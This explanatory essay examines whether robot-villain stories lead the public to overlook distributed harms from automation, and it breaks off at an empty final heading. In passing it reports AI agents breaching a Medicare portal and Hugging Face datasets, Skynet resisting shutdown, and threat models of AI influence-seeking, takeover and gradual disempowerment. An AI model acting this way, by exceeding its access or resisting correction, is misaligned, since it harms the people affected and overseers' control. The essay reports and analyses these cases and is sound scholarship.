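# Robot Villains and Systemic Harms in Public Understanding of Automation

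## The claim that robot villains hide distributed harms

Automation means handing work or decisions to machines and software. Films and news stories often portray it as a single robot, such as the Terminator that hunts people or the robot that takes somebody's job. Critics argue that much of the harm from automation instead builds up through welfare offices, labour markets and computer networks, as a result of choices by many people and firms. They think a public that expects a robot villain may overlook this harm or blame the wrong party for it.

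The clearest early statement of this argument is *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a review that the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published in December 2018 with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. The review warns that too much emphasis on implausible AI and humanoid robots "could overshadow issues that are already creating challenges today". The issues it names are the robustness of digital infrastructure, bias and error in decisions that rely on machine learning (software that finds patterns in data), and the loss of privacy, and it says such issues are often harder to tell as a compelling story. It also says that a discussion of the future of work is distorted if it covers only robots directly replacing people, because new forms of business can disrupt work too and automation often changes particular tasks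 within a job. In an earlier Royal Society article, the policy adviser Susannah Odell contrasted the dominant stories, which give AI human traits, with real AI, which includes systems that have no single location and sit inside other complex systems.

The review came out of four workshops held in Cambridge and London between May 2017 and May 2018. More than 150 people took part, including AI researchers, film and literary scholars, historians, journalists, policymakers and politicians. They discussed which stories about intelligent machines prevail, and what could be learned from the public arguments over nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate change. They did not measure whether people who watch robot films worry less about infrastructure. The review states that it is not a systematic review of the literature and that it covers only the English-speaking West. It also lists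 research still needed, including studies that would track media coverage of AI against public perception and policy. So "could overshadow" is an expert judgement about a plausible effect. It was also partly a starting point, since the organisers set up the project because they already saw a gap between the prevailing stories and the science. The Royal Society's press release, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), lost some of the review's caution by changing "potentially significant consequences" for research, funding and regulation to "significant consequences".

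Two of the review's own case studies complicate its argument. Some workshop participants thought fear of nuclear power had done some good because it pushed the people who built and ran the technology to take safety seriously. Genetically modified crops attracted worries about globalisation, corporate control and the legacy of colonialism, and the review concludes that a technology can become a focus for wider concerns, which then draw debate away from its actual risks and benefits. If that is right, worry about systemic harms can also distract people from the risks of the technology itself.

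Later versions of the argument are harsher. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, start from the word "AI", which lumps together methods, products, data centres and machines that do not exist yet. Talking about "AI" as one autonomous agent makes these look like a single thing. They argue that fear of this thing draws attention away from strained power grids, exploited workers and surveillance, and takes responsibility off the firms. They also think the firms' leaders encourage the fear, since a warning that a product could destroy civilisation advertises its power. The argument is conceptual and supported by examples, one of which fits it poorly. They report that posters at anti-AI protests feature killer robots, but also surveillance cameras and figures for chatbots' water use. At least some protesters seem able to worry about killer robots and these other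 harms at the same time.

### Four claims, and what could test them

The argument joins four claims, and any of them could be false while the others hold:

1. Popular stories personify automation.
2. Much of the real harm from automation is distributed.
3. The stories cause the public to underrate that harm.
4. Policy suffers as a result.

To personify a technology is to describe or picture it as a single being with its own intentions. The usual academic term, anthropomorphism, is broader. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use it for any attribution of human-like properties, including emotions and social skills, to something that is not human. A villain story is narrower than either. It is a story, fictional or factual, in which a machine is the antagonist that causes the harm. C-3PO, the translator robot in *Star Wars*, is personified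 but is not a villain. The workshops' experts judged human-shaped machines to be the norm in fiction. Content analysis, the systematic coding or counting of what a body of texts, films or images contains, can show how common personification and villain stories are, but not what audiences take away from them.

Distributed harm builds up from many decisions, organisations or small effects, with no single culprit. Some of it is infrastructural, meaning it comes from systems that other activities depend on, such as benefit administration, software networks or power supply. People and organisations can still be responsible for it. Behind a wrongful demand for money, for example, there may be a minister who wanted savings, an agency that removed a safeguard and a contractor that wrote the software, and each may have done something wrong.

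A related term, structural risk, refers to the risk of future harm that arises from interactions among many actors and systems, without anyone intending it. The idea comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). Zwetsloot and Dafoe noticed that analysts had been sorting AI's dangers into misuse and accidents. Both categories lead analysts to look for one agent, a malicious user or a careless engineer, whose better conduct would have made harm much less likely. They argued that in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would barely change the risk. They compared these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

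Theory of this kind can explain how harm can occur without a villain and what one should expect to see if it does, but it cannot show how common such harm is. Case records, such as court and inquiry findings, can establish who decided what in a particular case, though notorious cases are a poor guide to frequency. Labour-market data can show how employment changes in occupations where automation is introduced, but the cause of those changes can still be disputed.

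The argument depends mostly on the causal claim that stories make the public underrate distributed harm. Stories could do this in two quite different ways. First, the villain may take up worry or conversation that would otherwise have gone to the less vivid harm. The best-known version of this idea is the distraction hypothesis, that attention to AI catastrophe lowers concern about the harms AI does now. Second, stories may displace blame, shifting responsibility from the people and firms behind a machine to the machine or to someone else. Freire and colleagues worry that a phrase like "the AI decided" blurs the responsibility of developers, deployers and operators. Luccioni and LaCroix see the same problem in a July 2026 incident in which AI agents developed by OpenAI got into datasets on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They think talk of "rogue" agents recast a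 company's security failures as quirks of machine behaviour.

Whether people notice a harm and whom they blame for it are separate questions. Someone who reads about wrongful benefit debts may be furious about them but wrongly hold "the algorithm" responsible. Someone else may hold AI companies fully accountable for the danger of a future catastrophe and never think about benefit offices. Asking people how worried they are would therefore miss the half of the claim that concerns blame. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) offers one way to measure blame. Participants read short cases, such as one about a student who copies a wrong answer from an AI system, and rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system itself from most to least responsible.

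Ordinary surveys can show what people worry about and whom they blame at a given moment, but not what caused the worry. Establishing cause requires a survey experiment, in which researchers randomly assign people to see different material before they answer the same questions. Even then, the result applies only to the material people saw, and a single headline is a poor substitute for forty years of *Terminator* films.

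Freire and colleagues call the distraction question contested. They read the experimental evidence as weighing against a simple version of the hypothesis for individuals, but leaving open what happens to institutions' agendas, budgets and expertise. In the 2018 review, the Royal Society and its partners described two ways a story can affect law. Policymakers may respond to it because it resonates with voters, or it may influence them directly. In the second case, policy could go wrong even if public opinion stayed sensible, so the question about institutions matters even if the public is not distracted. The Royal Society and its partners feared that false alarms would lead governments to over-regulate, or to spend time on something that needs no regulation, and that hype would draw research money away from other fields. Laws, budgets and grants can show what governments and funders acted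 on, but they seldom show whether a film, a headline or an actual event prompted the action.

### Villain against system, later against now

Public argument about AI often sets a machine takeover against something like a biased or mistaken official decision. These differ in two respects at once. The takeover has one machine at its centre and lies in the future; the bad decision comes out of an organisation and is happening already. Separating the two contrasts gives four kinds of case:

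| | Now | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Single agent** | An AI agent breaches a government health portal | A machine takes over by force or deceit |
| **System** | An automated benefits system charges people for debts they do not owe | People slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state |

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached both public and non-public files. Machines that do harm by their own actions are now also in the news, and a factual story about one can be a villain story. It is therefore badly outdated to treat "robot" and "far future" as nearly the same thing, as was natural in 2018, when the Royal Society review put much of what the stories showed decades or even centuries away.

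Whether an incident becomes a robot villain story depends on how it is told. SBS News' headline *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) attributes the hack to the agent. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) attributes the breach to the company, and the summary beneath adds Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's complaint that OpenAI took too long to reveal it. Both headlines are accurate. The table's rows are harder to apply than its columns because they sort descriptions as well as events.

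On the "later" side, the common term is existential risk, which means the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The definition doesn't require a villain, though many people hear the term as another name for the robot uprising. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes a decisive form, an abrupt catastrophe such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine, from an accumulative form, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock makes it collapse. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how humans could lose influence as machines steadily replace their labour and judgement, without any machine making a coordinated bid for power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques the mechanisms in both accounts. Whether or not these accounts are right, a person looking for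 a robot villain would overlook the gradual catastrophes they warn about.

Immediate harm, which AI systems already cause through biased decisions or misinformation, for example, also differs from distributed harm. The Medicare breach was immediate, but it centred on an obvious machine.

Kasirzadeh suggests a historical reason why the two contrasts tend to appear together. Discussion of sudden catastrophe grew up around reinforcement learning, a branch of AI whose basic model is an agent acting on an environment, while researchers on ethical risks looked at a wider range of systems. The two groups also tended to hold different philosophical outlooks. The terms "near-term" and "long-term" have added to the confusion. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that researchers who divided AI's problems this way were conflating four questions: how advanced the AI is,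 how far off its effects are, how certain they are and how extreme. None of these questions is about whether the harm has a single source, so separating them would still leave the contrast between villains and systems unaddressed.

This limits what the available tests can show. If researchers show one group a headline about AI wiping out humanity and another group nothing, and both groups then worry equally about biased hiring software, that counts against the distraction hypothesis, which concerns catastrophe and present harm. It is much weaker evidence on whether a machine villain hides a distributed harm, because the headline and the hiring software differ in timing as well as in culprit. A cleaner test would keep the timing the same. Researchers could tell the same story of wrongful debts twice, once as the work of a rogue algorithm and once as the result of decisions by a ministry, an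 agency and a contractor, and then ask separately how serious the harm is and who should answer for it. They could do the same for future harms, comparing a takeover with a slow loss of influence.

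## Why a villain might draw attention away from a system

The worry that a villain can draw attention away from a system is older than the current argument about AI. *Privacy and Power* (Solove, 2001) raised it about the computer databases in which companies and government agencies were collecting records of people's purchases, incomes and habits. Journalists, politicians and judges usually compared the danger to Big Brother, the all-seeing state in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Daniel Solove, a law professor, thought a different novel described the danger better.

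Big Brother watches people to control them, and people who fear being watched begin to censor themselves. Anyone who understands privacy this way will look for a hostile watcher and for secrets the watcher might expose. Solove objected that most databases involve neither, and mainly contain dull facts such as marital status, occupation and hobbies. Computers do much of the processing, and the marketers who use the data want to sell things, not to crush dissent. Someone looking for Big Brother could therefore inspect such a database and decide it was harmless. Some commentators had tried to adapt the image by describing corporate "Little Brothers", but Solove thought this kept the same picture of surveillance.

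Solove preferred Franz Kafka's *The Trial*. Joseph K. wakes up to find officials in his apartment who tell him he is under arrest but do not know why. A court has a dossier on him that he cannot see. Its officials take almost no interest in him, and he spends the novel trying to resolve his case, until two of them execute him. Solove saw the same kind of power in databases. People can lose a job or a loan because of a record they know nothing about, through routine and indifference, with "no diabolical motive or secret plan for domination". One of his examples is Metromail, a marketing data company that exposed people to harm without anyone there having to intend it. It hired prison inmates to type in personal details, and one inmate used them to write sexually explicit letters to the people concerned. It also sold a list of more than 5,000 children to a television reporter posing as a well-known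 child murderer.

If Solove is right, we should expect people who think in terms of Big Brother to object to wiretaps but tolerate careless record-keeping, and the law to protect secrets better than it protects people from bad records. He gives evidence for the legal prediction, arguing that American privacy law grew up around the exposure of hidden things. His evidence about the public consists of quotations from judges, journalists and academics, which show how people who write about privacy talk but not what everyone else has in mind. The Daily Princetonian (2001) found two Princeton professors who doubted his analogy to Kafka's novel. One of them, the Kafka specialist Stanley Corngold, saw no parallel between online privacy and the events of the novel. This objection is weak because Solove never said the novel was realistic, and used its exaggerations to point out something about real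 institutions.

Solove's own later work raises a more serious difficulty. In *Kafka in the Age of AI*, Solove and Hartzog (2024) observe that most privacy laws have tried to cure the powerlessness Kafka described by giving individuals rights to see, correct or delete their data. They think this approach has failed because people hand control straight back, and often blame themselves when someone misuses their data. They argue that the law should instead restrict what organisations may do. Dropping the villain therefore does not guarantee good policy, since lawmakers had noticed that individuals were powerless and, in their view, still wrote the wrong laws.

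Solove's comparison is useful because both of his pictures describe the same databases at the same time, so the contrast between villain and system is not confused with the contrast between the future and the present. But his villain is a human government, so applying his argument to robots requires assuming that a machine with intentions would capture attention the way a dictator does.

### Stories about people and stories about conditions

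The political scientist Shanto Iyengar tested a related idea using television news. He distinguished episodic stories, which cover a particular person or event, from thematic stories, which cover general conditions. The theory is that viewers look for a cause among the things a story shows them. They would look to the man and his choices after a report on one unemployed man, but to the economy and the government after a report on the unemployment rate.

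Iyengar (1987), in *Television News and Citizens' Explanations of National Affairs*, reported that the framing of a story changed how people explained national problems, and that their explanations in turn affected how they rated the president. According to anonymous study notes on the paper, posted in 2008, participants watched seven news stories, one of which differed between groups, and then answered open-ended questions. One version of the unemployment story covered high unemployment, and another covered an unemployed person. People who saw the story about the person were more supportive of President Reagan, apparently because they saw the problem as personal rather than the government's. Iyengar (1996), in *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues*, concluded more broadly that because television relies on episodic stories, viewers hold private individuals responsible for problems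 such as poverty and terrorism, and political leaders escape scrutiny.

A robot villain story is episodic almost by definition, so Iyengar's theory predicts that viewers will blame the robot rather than the ministry or the company. The stories about poverty and unemployment are only loosely comparable, because the individual they show is the person who suffers, and viewers blame that person. Stories about crime and terrorism are a closer comparison, since they show a perpetrator. The theory also raises a problem for critics of robot stories. A reporter who wants to expose a bad benefits system will typically start with one claimant who received a wrongful demand for money. According to the theory, that report should also draw attention away from the system, even though it has no robot in it.

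Iyengar also distinguished responsibility for causing a problem from responsibility for fixing it. For *How Citizens Think about National Issues* (1989), people from Suffolk County, New York, filled in questionnaires before and after watching videotapes on poverty, racial inequality, crime or terrorism. The distinction is useful for automation because someone could believe that a rogue program caused the wrongful debts and still expect the minister to repay them.

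Later research has not always found effects in the direction Iyengar predicted. Boukes (2022), in *Episodic and Thematic Framing Effects on the Attribution of Responsibility*, matched a content analysis of Dutch news about the 2009–2015 economic crisis with a panel survey of 3,270 people. The study covers news that people encountered in ordinary life, but it gives weaker evidence about cause than a laboratory experiment because Boukes could not assign people to watch particular news. Episodic news made people less likely to hold individual citizens responsible, the opposite of Iyengar's result. As Iyengar would expect, episodic news also lowered the responsibility people assigned to politicians and thematic news raised it, but both effects occurred mainly among people with right-wing economic views. Predictions about how a robot story affects the public should therefore consider who is watching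 it.

### Infrastructure and scapegoats

People can overlook a system even without a villain to distract them. In *The Ethnography of Infrastructure* (1999), the sociologist Susan Leigh Star noted that people stop noticing infrastructure while it works and notice it again when it breaks, for example when a server goes down or a bridge washes out. Harm that builds up while a system runs normally involves no breakdown to draw attention to it. Star added that infrastructure for one person can be an obstacle for another, as stairs are for someone in a wheelchair. Similarly, managers may think a benefits computer is working well while the people who get its letters know otherwise.

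Critics of robot stories can use Star's point that people overlook infrastructure, but it also offers another explanation for the neglect they blame on villains. If Star is right, people would overlook benefits software even if nobody had made *The Terminator*, just as few people think about water pipes, which have no famous villain. To show that the villain adds to the neglect, critics would have to show that people neglect automated systems more than they neglect equally dull systems without a villain.

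Stanley Cohen developed moral panic theory in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of the reaction to fights between two British youth groups, the mods and the rockers. As Luccioni and LaCroix summarise Cohen's sequence, the media exaggerate a minor incident, politicians and other authorities condemn the culprits, experts offer diagnoses, and the state introduces punishments or surveillance that outlast the panic. Cohen called the blamed group a folk devil. In *Policing the Crisis* (1978), a study of alarm over street robbery in Britain, Stuart Hall and colleagues argued that elites amplify such threats when society is unstable, which directs the public's frustration at a visible culprit instead of the failures that caused it.

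This account predicts that concern should exceed the actual harm and that the structural problem should drop out of discussion. The first prediction is hard to check for AI catastrophe. Researchers can compare alarm about robbery with crime figures, but there are no figures for machine takeovers. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, reported in *AISN #81* (September 2026) that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Anyone who agrees with Hubinger will think the public worries too little, so calling the worry a panic assumes that he is wrong.

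### "AI" as a folk devil

Luccioni and LaCroix combine moral panic theory with an argument about language. They say that the word "AI" lumps unlike things together, that there are no agreed conditions for something to count as AI, and that the things people call AI may have no common nature. None of these claims implies the others. The word still expresses a strong value judgment, because calling a product AI suggests that it is sophisticated, autonomous and perhaps authoritative.

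Luccioni and LaCroix's best example of one word covering unlike things concerns the climate. In a 2026 interview, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that the world would use much more fossil fuel in the next few years, but also that people who want a sustainable future should "lean into AI". Luccioni and LaCroix reply that climate researchers mostly use small predictive models, while large language models, which need vastly more energy, are driving the construction of data centres. Calling both "AI" makes the benefits of the small models seem to justify the large ones. This example has no villain, because a vague word can draw attention away from infrastructure with a promise just as well as with a threat.

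People who are anxious about jobs, surveillance or energy bills direct their anxiety at "AI" as a single agent. Luccioni and LaCroix call this an inverted moral panic. In Cohen's version, respectable authorities stir up fear of a marginal group. Luccioni and LaCroix say the main alarmists here are the executives, chief scientists and investors of the leading AI companies, and the folk devil is an exaggerated version of the companies' own products. Besides advertising those products, the fear can justify licensing rules and compliance costs that a small competitor could not afford. It also makes AI seem so exceptional that ordinary law on negligence or product safety seems not to apply.

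Critics can unintentionally help AI companies when they attack AI as a single unstoppable force, because they accept the companies' description of it. Confusion about the target can also have more immediate effects, as when vandals wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on the walls of Mila, a research institute in Montréal.

Luccioni and LaCroix go too far in concluding that policy aimed at "AI" must fail if the word covers no unified class of technologies. Governments regulate medicines, although a vaccine and an aspirin have little in common. They themselves report that since August 2026 the European Union's AI Act has required AI providers to mark generated content, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted watermarks as a result.

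Their evidence is also hard to reconcile with the claim that fear of AI hides physical infrastructure. They note that, during the supposed panic, most Americans opposed building more data centres, and San Francisco, New York State and Thailand all temporarily halted construction. They could answer that a data centre is a large building with neighbours, and that less visible systems still go unnoticed, which would fit Star's account. But in that case, the visibility of the harm explains more than the presence of a villain does. They also describe the distraction by contrasting a hypothetical future system that escapes control with present disputes over data, resources and power. Even if they are right about that, it would not show whether the audience was responding to the villain or to the threat being in the future.

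Rehak (2025) argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that agency requires intentions of one's own, that AI systems get their goals from outside, and that calling them agents therefore diverts attention from the companies and authorities that deploy them. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents did things their developers had not intended make it risky to rest the argument on AI systems having no intentions of their own. But even if they did have such intentions, the companies and authorities that deploy them would still be responsible, just as a dog's owner is responsible when it bites someone.

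An article in The Conversation (2026) traces the problem to what the political theorist Langdon Winner called "autonomous technology", the idea that machines have taken on a life of their own. It advises writers not to make AI the subject of a sentence when it is really a tool. It also recommends shifting attention from technology to the humans who guide it, and from apocalyptic visions to present risks, as though these belonged together, but they are separate choices.

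### Are the warnings marketing?

The charge that companies warn of catastrophe to sell their products is partly about motive, and some recent warnings are hard to reconcile with that motive. *AISN #81* also reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, called on safety-minded staff to quit. Companies would not want either warning as marketing. Coxon gave up a job, and Bengio's advice, if people took it, would deprive the companies of employees they need.

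This difficulty appears in Luccioni and LaCroix's own paper. Its introduction mentions warnings from some of the field's most respected researchers and open letters with thousands of signatures, which are hard to reconcile with the later statement that company insiders are the main source of alarm. They also list headlines to show how prominent talk of catastrophe has become, including one about Anthropic warning of existential risks in a filing. Companies that sell shares to the public have a legal duty to disclose serious risks, so a warning in a filing may have more to do with meeting that duty than with advertising.

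Making a sacrifice to give a warning is evidence of sincerity. It doesn't show that the warning is correct or that the company doesn't profit from it. An investor might read about Coxon's resignation and conclude that Anthropic's products must be extremely powerful. Luccioni and LaCroix can still argue that such warnings help the companies, since they already say that critics do so by accident. But that is a claim about how investors and regulators react, and it no longer accuses anyone of bad faith. If an executive's warning and a resignation in protest both help the company, Luccioni and LaCroix need to say what kind of warning would hurt it, or their claim risks becoming impossible to refute.

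### What the Terminator can do for a subject

skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks people who worry about AI should stop disowning *The Terminator*. The post responds to a 2021 podcast in which the host, Matt Yglesias, asked whether AI could really threaten humanity, after recalling how much he had loved *Terminator 2* as a child. His guest, the journalist Kelsey Piper, answered that the risk does not look much like the film. skluug would have said yes. The film and the real concern share two premises: AI may become more powerful than people, and it may not share their goals. Telling people that the film is irrelevant throws away an interest they already have.

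skluug also corrects a common complaint about the plot. Skynet, the military computer network in the films, does not hate humanity. It attacks because it sees people as a threat, and in the second film it fights back when its operators try to switch it off. The lines that skluug quotes to prove this contain something else of interest. Before Skynet attacks, a funding bill passes and "Human decisions are removed from strategic defense". So the most famous robot villain story does include an account of how institutions gave a machine control of infrastructure, although it takes up a few seconds. Nobody can tell from the script whether audiences remember the funding bill as well as they remember the cyborg.

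As evidence that films help, skluug cites asteroids. The philosopher Toby Ord recalled that *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* came out around the time that asteroid preparedness won lasting support from both American parties. This is weak evidence that the films caused this support, because a comet had already struck Jupiter and been in the news. Ord was also not optimistic about repeating the success with other risks. But skluug does not mention that asteroids have no intentions. If those films did bring people to the subject, a vivid disaster was enough without a villain, and perhaps a vivid story about a failing benefits system or power grid could do the same.

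The defence is narrower than it may seem. skluug wants people to take machine takeover seriously, and a film about it might well achieve that. But the film wouldn't necessarily also make them curious about automated welfare decisions, and the survey experiments on distraction are more direct evidence on that question than any film plot.

### What data could settle

Some of these disagreements are not empirical. Researchers can't use a survey to determine whether "AI" names one kind of thing, and whether concern about extinction is excessive depends on a probability that nobody can measure from past events. But most of the steps connecting a villain to public neglect are empirical claims about what people notice, whom they blame or how they spend money.

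| Claim | Data that would bear on it |
| --- | --- |
| People picture harm from automation as the work of a single agent | Open-ended questions about what harm they imagine, asked before they see any material |
| A story with a single culprit takes blame off organisations | Experiments that vary the culprit and keep the harm and its timing the same |
| The villain adds to the ordinary neglect of infrastructure | Coverage and concern for similar-sized harms from automated systems and from systems with no famous villain |
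| Alarm about catastrophe pushes out other AI news | Counts of stories on biased decisions or wrongful debts before and after a surge of alarm, such as the one that followed Coxon's resignation |
| Warnings make AI companies more valuable | Share prices and investment after dated warnings, with executives' warnings and protest resignations counted separately |
| Villain films bring people to the wider subject | Studies that follow viewers and record what they later read, discuss or support |

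The share-price test would be fairly easy to run for listed companies. Luccioni and LaCroix cite a similar study on a different question, which found that shares fell over the following months at 56% of companies that announced job cuts. They cite nothing comparable for warnings of catastrophe, although such evidence would matter more to their argument.

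## How harm can arise with no villain

Suppose a welfare agency uses software to decide 10 million claims a year, and the software gets 1% of them, or 100,000, wrong. If the agency has 500 local offices, there are about 200 errors per office each year, or four a week among nearly 400 claims. A clerk who hears four complaints in a week has little reason to suspect a common cause, and the claimants do not know one another, so each complaint looks like an isolated mistake.

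The total alone does not show that the software is worse than people. If clerks had got 2% of the claims wrong, switching to the software would have halved the agency's errors. But clerks tend to make different mistakes from one another, while a program makes the same mistake about everyone whose case shares some feature, such as irregular pay. The 100,000 errors may therefore fall on one kind of claimant, year after year. If somebody notices the pattern, a single repair could help all of them.

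Averages can hide racial disparities even from people who check for them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants through online games and had tried to remove bias from every model it built. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. American regulators become suspicious when a hiring process selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes this test. When each position was tested separately, about 11% failed for Black applicants, and those positions had received about 26% of Black applicants' applications. These figures cover only applicants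 who chose to state their race.

### The same answer everywhere

An error also does more damage if several organisations make it about the same person. Suppose five employers each reject half of their applicants. If they decide independently, the chance that all five reject a given applicant is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 3%. If all five use the same screening tool in the same way, they reject the same people, and the chance is 50%. Each employer rejects half of its applicants in both cases, so none could discover the difference from its own records.

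Researchers call many firms' reliance on one tool algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows mathematically that even without such a shock, sharing an algorithm can make the firms' decisions worse overall, even if it is more accurate than whatever each firm would have used alone. Firms that share a ranking lose the chance that one firm's own assessment will spot a good candidate whom another's missed.

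The moral objection to firms sharing a decision tool is that the same people may be rejected everywhere. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) traces this objection mainly to the philosopher Kathleen Creel, who warned with Deborah Hellman in 2022 of "algorithmic leviathans". Creel argues that the people shut out could reasonably reject the arrangement if a cheap alternative would shut out fewer. Her preferred alternative is for firms to add some randomness to their decisions.

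*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found that models trained on the same data reliably gave more uniform outcomes, while results were mixed for models built on a shared foundation model, a large general-purpose system that developers adapt. Bommasani and colleagues used the pymetrics records to study software that employers were actually using. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. At the software's average rejection rate of 41.8%, independent decisions would have produced about 3%. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, again more than expected by chance. Part of the reason is that pymetrics reuses a person's game results for 330 days, and twelve of the games are the same for every position, so one poor session can count against someone in later applications.

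The measured effect is much smaller than the jump from 3% to 50%, because employers rarely used identical tools. They shared 42 models, and very few people applied to two companies that used the same one. The researchers also had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 models, and all 939 people with results passed at least 52. Even so, an applicant would have needed about 25 applications, instead of 10, to bring the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1%.

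The comparison with ordinary hiring is less convincing. It relies on a reanalysis of an experiment in which other researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. The reanalysis found no more blanket rejection than chance would produce, but the experimenters had designed the applications to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and recruiters working separately might well agree about which ones are weak. Some of the extra rejection in the pymetrics data may therefore reflect differences between applicants that any method would have picked up.

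Hedden and Raghavan raise a more basic objection. The five-employer calculation assumes that a firm hires everyone who scores above a fixed line, but most firms have a fixed number of jobs. Take three candidates and two firms with one job each. If the firms share a ranking, one hires the top candidate and the other hires the runner-up. If they rank separately, two candidates still get jobs and one does not. Before anyone knows the rankings, each candidate's chance of getting no job is one in three either way. Monoculture can change who goes without work but has no obvious effect on how many do. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reaches a similarly mild conclusion about overall welfare in its model of a hiring market, though a small total loss can be large for the few people who bear it.

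The objection works for jobs but not for every automated decision. A benefits office does not have a fixed number of people to accuse of fraud, so if several agencies use the same faulty fraud score, nobody gains what a wrongly accused person loses. A fixed cutoff is also realistic for the first stage of hiring, since pymetrics usually recommended anyone who scored above 0.5. Shared screening can therefore increase the number of people whom no recruiter considers, even if the number of jobs stays the same. Hedden and Raghavan think this matters little unless it changes who gets hired.

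### No one responsible for the total

If one of the five employers switched to an independent test, the share of applicants whom all five reject would fall from 50% to 25%. But that employer would still reject half of its own applicants, so it would see no benefit. It would also have no duty to switch, because American guidelines on discrimination apply to how an employer fills a particular job. Every employer can comply with them, and the vendor can check every model for bias, while the same person is rejected everywhere, because no one is responsible for counting a person's rejections across employers.

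Responsibility becomes more or less diffuse depending partly on whom the law gives duties to. A regulator could require vendors to report how many applicants are rejected by every employer they serve, which would make someone accountable for the total.

Some of the people involved often behave badly, but the pressure on them still explains more than their characters do. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car had detected the victim in time, although commentators first blamed poor machine vision. Engineers had switched off its emergency brake because they worried that jerky braking would look bad next to competitors while a new chief executive was deciding whether to keep their unit. Replacements for those engineers would have faced the same pressure.

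### Catastrophes without a culprit

Nothing in these mechanisms limits how severe the harm can be or determines when it will happen. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of structural risk is nuclear war. A country that can retaliate after an attack does not need to fire early. If AI helps a rival track that country's submarines and mobile missiles, the country may fear losing them and feel pressure to fire first in a crisis. The resulting war might be fought without any AI system and begin without any malfunction. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to a disputed explanation of the First World War, in which the railways worked as planned but their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all.

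*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes how harm could build gradually. Machine learning is especially good at pursuing goals that people can measure over short periods. It is easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than their real control over resources. A police force that judged its software by reported crimes might end up with software that made crimes harder to report. As institutions hand more decisions to such systems, Christiano expects the measures to diverge from what people wanted, while human reasoning becomes too weak by comparison to correct the problem.

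The second half of Christiano's account, a well-known alternative to the robot takeover story, also leads to a takeover. In it, AI systems that seek influence spread because they are good at getting and keeping it, and their behaviour ends in a sudden breakdown. In the discussion under Christiano's post, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that the wording led readers to think that no robot armies would seize control. Christiano agreed that there had been a miscommunication about how the story ends, and said that the second half "really is more like Terminator".

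Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a story set in 2040. By then AI-generated propaganda has ruined public debate, household devices are easy to hack, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Unstable markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any news source, and governments busy with their own crises fail to cooperate and slide into war. The story does have a villain, whoever launched the cyberattack, but it counts as accumulative because the earlier damage has left society unable to recover from the blackout.

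Gradual disempowerment can happen without an attacker. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because these institutions need people. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Companies need workers, whose wages then make them customers. If AI systems did most of the work, a state could fund itself by taxing AI profits and keep order with machines that never disobey. Citizens might still vote, but a government that ignored them would lose much less by doing so.

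Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue as a partial precedent, because governments that do not depend on taxing their citizens tend to be less answerable to them. Norway, however, grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, which suggests that established institutions can survive when a state needs its taxpayers less. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its police and ministries, and the worry is about a state that would not need its citizens even for that work.

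The obvious remedies could make matters worse. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. The companies could meanwhile spend their growing wealth on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. In the milder outcome, people are richer than they are today but have little say over what the economy is for. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they cannot afford necessities. This kind of loss of control could end in human extinction, even though *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes it as unintentional, involving many agents and lacking a single defining event.

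### Would people stop it in time?

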